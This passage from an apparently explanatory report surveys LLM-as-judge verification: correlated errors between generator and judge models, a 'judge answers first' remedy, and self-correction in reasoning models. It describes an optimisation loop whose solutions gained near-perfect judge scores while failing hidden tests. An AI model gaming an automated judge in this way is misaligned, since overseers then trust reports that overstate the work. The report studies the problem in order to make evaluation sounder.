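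The test conditions favoured this remedy. The judge got 93% of the problems right when it solved them independently, while the generator, which was the same model with its reasoning mode off, got about 20%. The judge therefore seldom made the generator's mistakes. In an ordinary revision loop, both would usually reason equally well, and their mistakes would probably overlap more. Zhou acknowledges that the remedy depends on largely independent errors.

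Suppose the generator and judge each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, and the judge accepts an answer only if it matches its own. If their errors are independent, they both get about 4 of the same questions wrong. If their wrong answers to those questions match one time in ten, 0.4 wrong answers pass on average. If the judge instead makes exactly the same mistakes as the generator, all 20 pass.

| Errors (all numbers invented) | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
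|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, rarely coinciding | 0.4 | 64 | 99.4% |
| Partly shared | 6 | 70 | 92.1% |
| Identical | 20 | 80 | 80.0% |

(In the middle row, the judge is wrong on half of the generator's 20 wrong answers and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases.)

When the judge and generator make identical errors, the check is useless, because the share of correct answers stays at 80%. The judge is equally accurate in every row, so testing its accuracy alone would not reveal the difference. Independent errors also have a drawback, since in the first row the judge rejects 16 correct answers, which the generator would then have to revise.

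### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested Zhou's remedy in a loop that does not change the model's weights. In each of 12 rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight solutions to a small Python task, and the best two became the starting point for the next round. Half of each score came from tests that the loop could use, and half came from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. Hidden tests served as the independent measure. The table shows how many of the 96 solutions in each run scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

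| Task | Ordinary judge, two runs | Judge answers first, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

In the interval task, the program should merge only ranges that overlap or touch. The winning solution also merged 1–2 with 3–4, which neither overlap nor touch. The judge gave it a perfect score and cited the faulty line as a reason. Requiring the judge to solve the task before scoring eliminated the problem.

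On the duration task, the judge's own solution wrongly accepted malformed durations, so solutions with the same fault matched the judge's answer. One run mostly recovered, but the other ended with an average of 0.667 on the hidden tests, the same score as the judge's own solution, while the loop reported 0.99.

Opus's success on the interval task may have been partly luck. When Gozel separately asked it to solve the task three times, it succeeded once. If its true success rate is one in three, it would solve the task in both runs only one time in nine. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the task all three times, and as an ordinary judge it let through only 4 faulty solutions out of 96. A user can therefore learn more about a judge by having it attempt a sample of the actual tasks than by considering its general capability.

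Gozel's evidence is thin. It covers four tasks, two of which produced no inflation, with two runs for each main comparison. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated judges, but has published the tests and run records. Zhou's coding experiment supports the same conclusion. Having the judge answer first cut the gap between approval and hidden test results from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-weight judge, but widened it from 59 to 64 points for the 1.7-billion-weight judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

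The remedy is also rare in practice. Gozel examined the default judges in eight popular evaluation frameworks and found 24 configurations where it could apply. None required the judge to commit to an answer first. Nine had the judge reason through the problem with the proposed answer in view, the instruction that failed in Zhou's test.

### How often models make the same mistake

Whether the first or last row of the invented table is closer to reality depends on how often models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. In a second collection of 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random choice. More accurate models shared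 more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Multiple-choice questions probably overstate how often wrong answers coincide, because they offer only a few wrong options and question writers make some of them tempting. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly picked the same option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

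Newer judges overlap heavily too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known labels. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. With an error rate of 8%, this means that when one judge is wrong, another has roughly a 60% chance of being wrong as well. The correlation between their errors, $\rho$, was 0.56. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

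$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{3}{1+2(0.56)} \approx 1.4$$

Three judges from three companies therefore provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Small open models shared few errors with the frontier models, but they mainly made more errors of their own. A mixed panel of 11 judges was right on 91.5% of pairs by majority vote, slightly below the 93.3% for the three frontier judges.

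Using a different model can still help. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), the error correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models in the same family and 0.47 across families. Most of the drop came from switching to another model within the same family. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that adding a second family did not reduce shared errors. Whether two models come from different companies is a poor guide to whether their errors are independent, so it is better to measure shared errors on examples with known answers.

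### Correcting one's own reasoning

Without outside feedback, a model has to find its mistakes with the same knowledge that produced them. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that language models struggled to correct their reasoning unless they were told which answers were wrong. A model may lack the knowledge to see the mistake, or may have the knowledge and not use it.

Tsui's experiment with planted errors points to the second cause, since models without built-in reasoning often corrected an error in the user's message but not the same error in their own reply. Tsui attributes this to their training examples, which typically contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that signal a change of course. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that contained corrections reduced the difference by 76%.

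Reasoning models, whose training includes many such examples, showed little or no difference. Qwen3-235B reached the right answer after 33% of the errors planted in its own reply with its reasoning mode off, and after 88% with it on. The old finding that models overlook errors in their own replies therefore cannot be assumed to hold for current reasoning models, though Tsui's tests did not include the frontier models released in 2026.

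A model that corrects errors during its first attempt may not benefit from a further attempt. Reasoning models often produce more solutions after their first. *FoE* (2026) reports that 67.1% of the models' responses to errors in the first solution were true corrections. In later solutions, 64.2% were fake corrections and 31.1% were refusals to correct, which leaves less than 5% for true corrections. This fits the finding by Lu and colleagues that reasoning models gain very little from checking their own finished answers.

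As with the transcribed tables, even a good self-correction method can do harm if most drafts are already right. *REIN* (2026) describes a method that combines reflection with the option of declining to answer. Reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 correct ones (0.9%). If those rates held on other questions, reflection would spoil more answers than it corrected once more than about 92% of first drafts were correct.
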